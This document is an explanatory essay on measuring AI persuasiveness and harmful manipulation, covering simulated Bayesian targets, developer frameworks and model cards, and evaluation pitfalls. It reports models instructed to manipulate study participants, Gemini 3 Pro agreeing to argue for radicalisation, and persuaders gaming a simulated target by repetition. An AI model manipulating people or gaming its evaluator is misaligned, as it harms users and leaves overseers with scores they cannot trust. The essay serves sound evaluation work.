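The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When α and β are both 1, the update follows Bayes' rule. A β below 1 describes someone who reacts too little to evidence. Suppose a resident gives the bridge a 0.4 chance of being cheaper, which is odds of 2 to 3, and then hears evidence of strength 3. Under Bayes' rule, her belief rises to about 0.67. If β is 0.5 and α is still 1, it rises only to about 0.54.

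Large models could roughly follow such rules when instructed to, but small ones often couldn't. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models by rewarding beliefs close to the calculated ones, which cut the models' errors by an average of 26.5% when the equations had values outside the training range. Even the large models departed from the rules in some ways. The researchers report that models told to follow Bayes' rule still convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first.

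If a simulated target follows an equation, that shows it can be controlled, but not that it resembles a real person. To compare simulated decisions with real ones, Cheng and colleagues used 56,623 cases from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey. They estimated α and β from the verdicts in each session and gave these values to the models. Among stronger models, this matched the real verdicts about 5 to 9% better than asking the model to play a particular kind of person. The result is useful evidence about patterns in old verdicts, but weak evidence about how someone today would respond to a chatbot.

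Simulated targets are good enough for finding software faults, discarding hopeless prompts before a test with people, and training a persuader on varied listeners. Cheng and colleagues found that small persuaders trained against several kinds of simulated court changed beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than those trained only against a Bayesian one. The gain held when GPT-5-mini played the court, but that still only shows success against a model.

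To estimate or rank persuasiveness, an evaluator needs a target whose responses have already matched people's. Several known persuaders should rank in the same order with the target as with people, on topics that weren't used to build it. The target's views should also barely change after a control chat, and it shouldn't be much easier to persuade of a claim than of its opposite. The target with the map in its instructions failed that last check badly, since GPT-5 raised its support for letting former felons vote by 92 points but couldn't lower it at all.

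### What developers test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company still labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security to prevent theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

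*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the tests behind this threshold. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made simulated investment decisions or chose dietary supplements, among other tasks. Some saw material that involved no AI. Others talked with a model instructed to manipulate them, or with one steering them without such instructions.

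The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject didn't predict success on another. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a model's failure to sell supplements that it would also fail to sell a bad investment.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model changed beliefs more than the non-AI material did, with a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This was below the alert threshold at which the company would examine the risk more closely. An odds ratio of 3.6 is hard to interpret without the rate at which people changed their beliefs anyway, because it could mean an increase from 20% to about 47% or from 2% to about 7%.

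The model card contains neither that rate nor the alert threshold. It also gives a figure only for changes in belief, although the framework's threshold requires changes in behaviour too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the strategies that changed attitudes most weren't reliably the ones that produced signatures, which is a reason to report both.

A capable model is more dangerous if it will readily help with harmful persuasion. King therefore distinguishes efficacy (whether the model changes minds) from propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested a related kind of willingness by asking models to persuade users of harmful positions, including support for radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for the most extreme positions.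 Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request without any tricks to get around its safeguards, which its odds ratio alone would not have shown.

Other developers handle persuasion risks differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, among the capabilities the company assesses. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's risk thresholds, and said it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead.

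A longer report doesn't necessarily make scores clearer. The safety report for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, has 217 pages. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi welcomes its length but complains that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant. For a persuasion score to be clear, a report would need to include at least how far each group's views shifted, the number of people, the model's instructions and the share of its claims that were accurate.

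### Four common mistakes

If the same model labels the moves and scores the persuasion, the two results may agree only because they share its biases. A model biased toward a message may label it as strong evidence and also predict that it will change minds. Evaluators can avoid this by taking the outcome from people's ratings, as Moore did in the experiments with human targets. The labeller also shouldn't see those ratings, because they could influence its labels.

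An evaluator can mistake length for skill. Two of de Wynter and Yuan's participants complained that the model replied too fast to keep up with, and one thought the long replies were meant to disorient them. The evaluator should equalise length and speed when testing who argues better, but leave them alone when measuring how much influence a model could have in use.

Asking persuaders what strategy they used is quick but unreliable. De Wynter and Yuan had their debating model name its strategy at every turn, from a list that included challenge, question and concession. Counting these names would show how the model described its messages, but the descriptions might be wrong. Listeners can also be wrong about what influenced them. Those who knew or suspected that a player was an AI often said this hadn't affected their choice of winner, but de Wynter and Yuan doubt it, because the two groups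 agreed so little about who had won.

The most damaging mistake is to train a model against the judge or simulated target that will later test it. A persuader trained against Moore's simplest target could learn to keep repeating its claim, which would raise its score but might make it less persuasive to people. Using the same target's reactions to choose the best of fifty prompts creates a milder version of the problem, even without training. An evaluator should ask which judges and targets the developer used to train the model or choose prompts, and leave all of them out of the final test.
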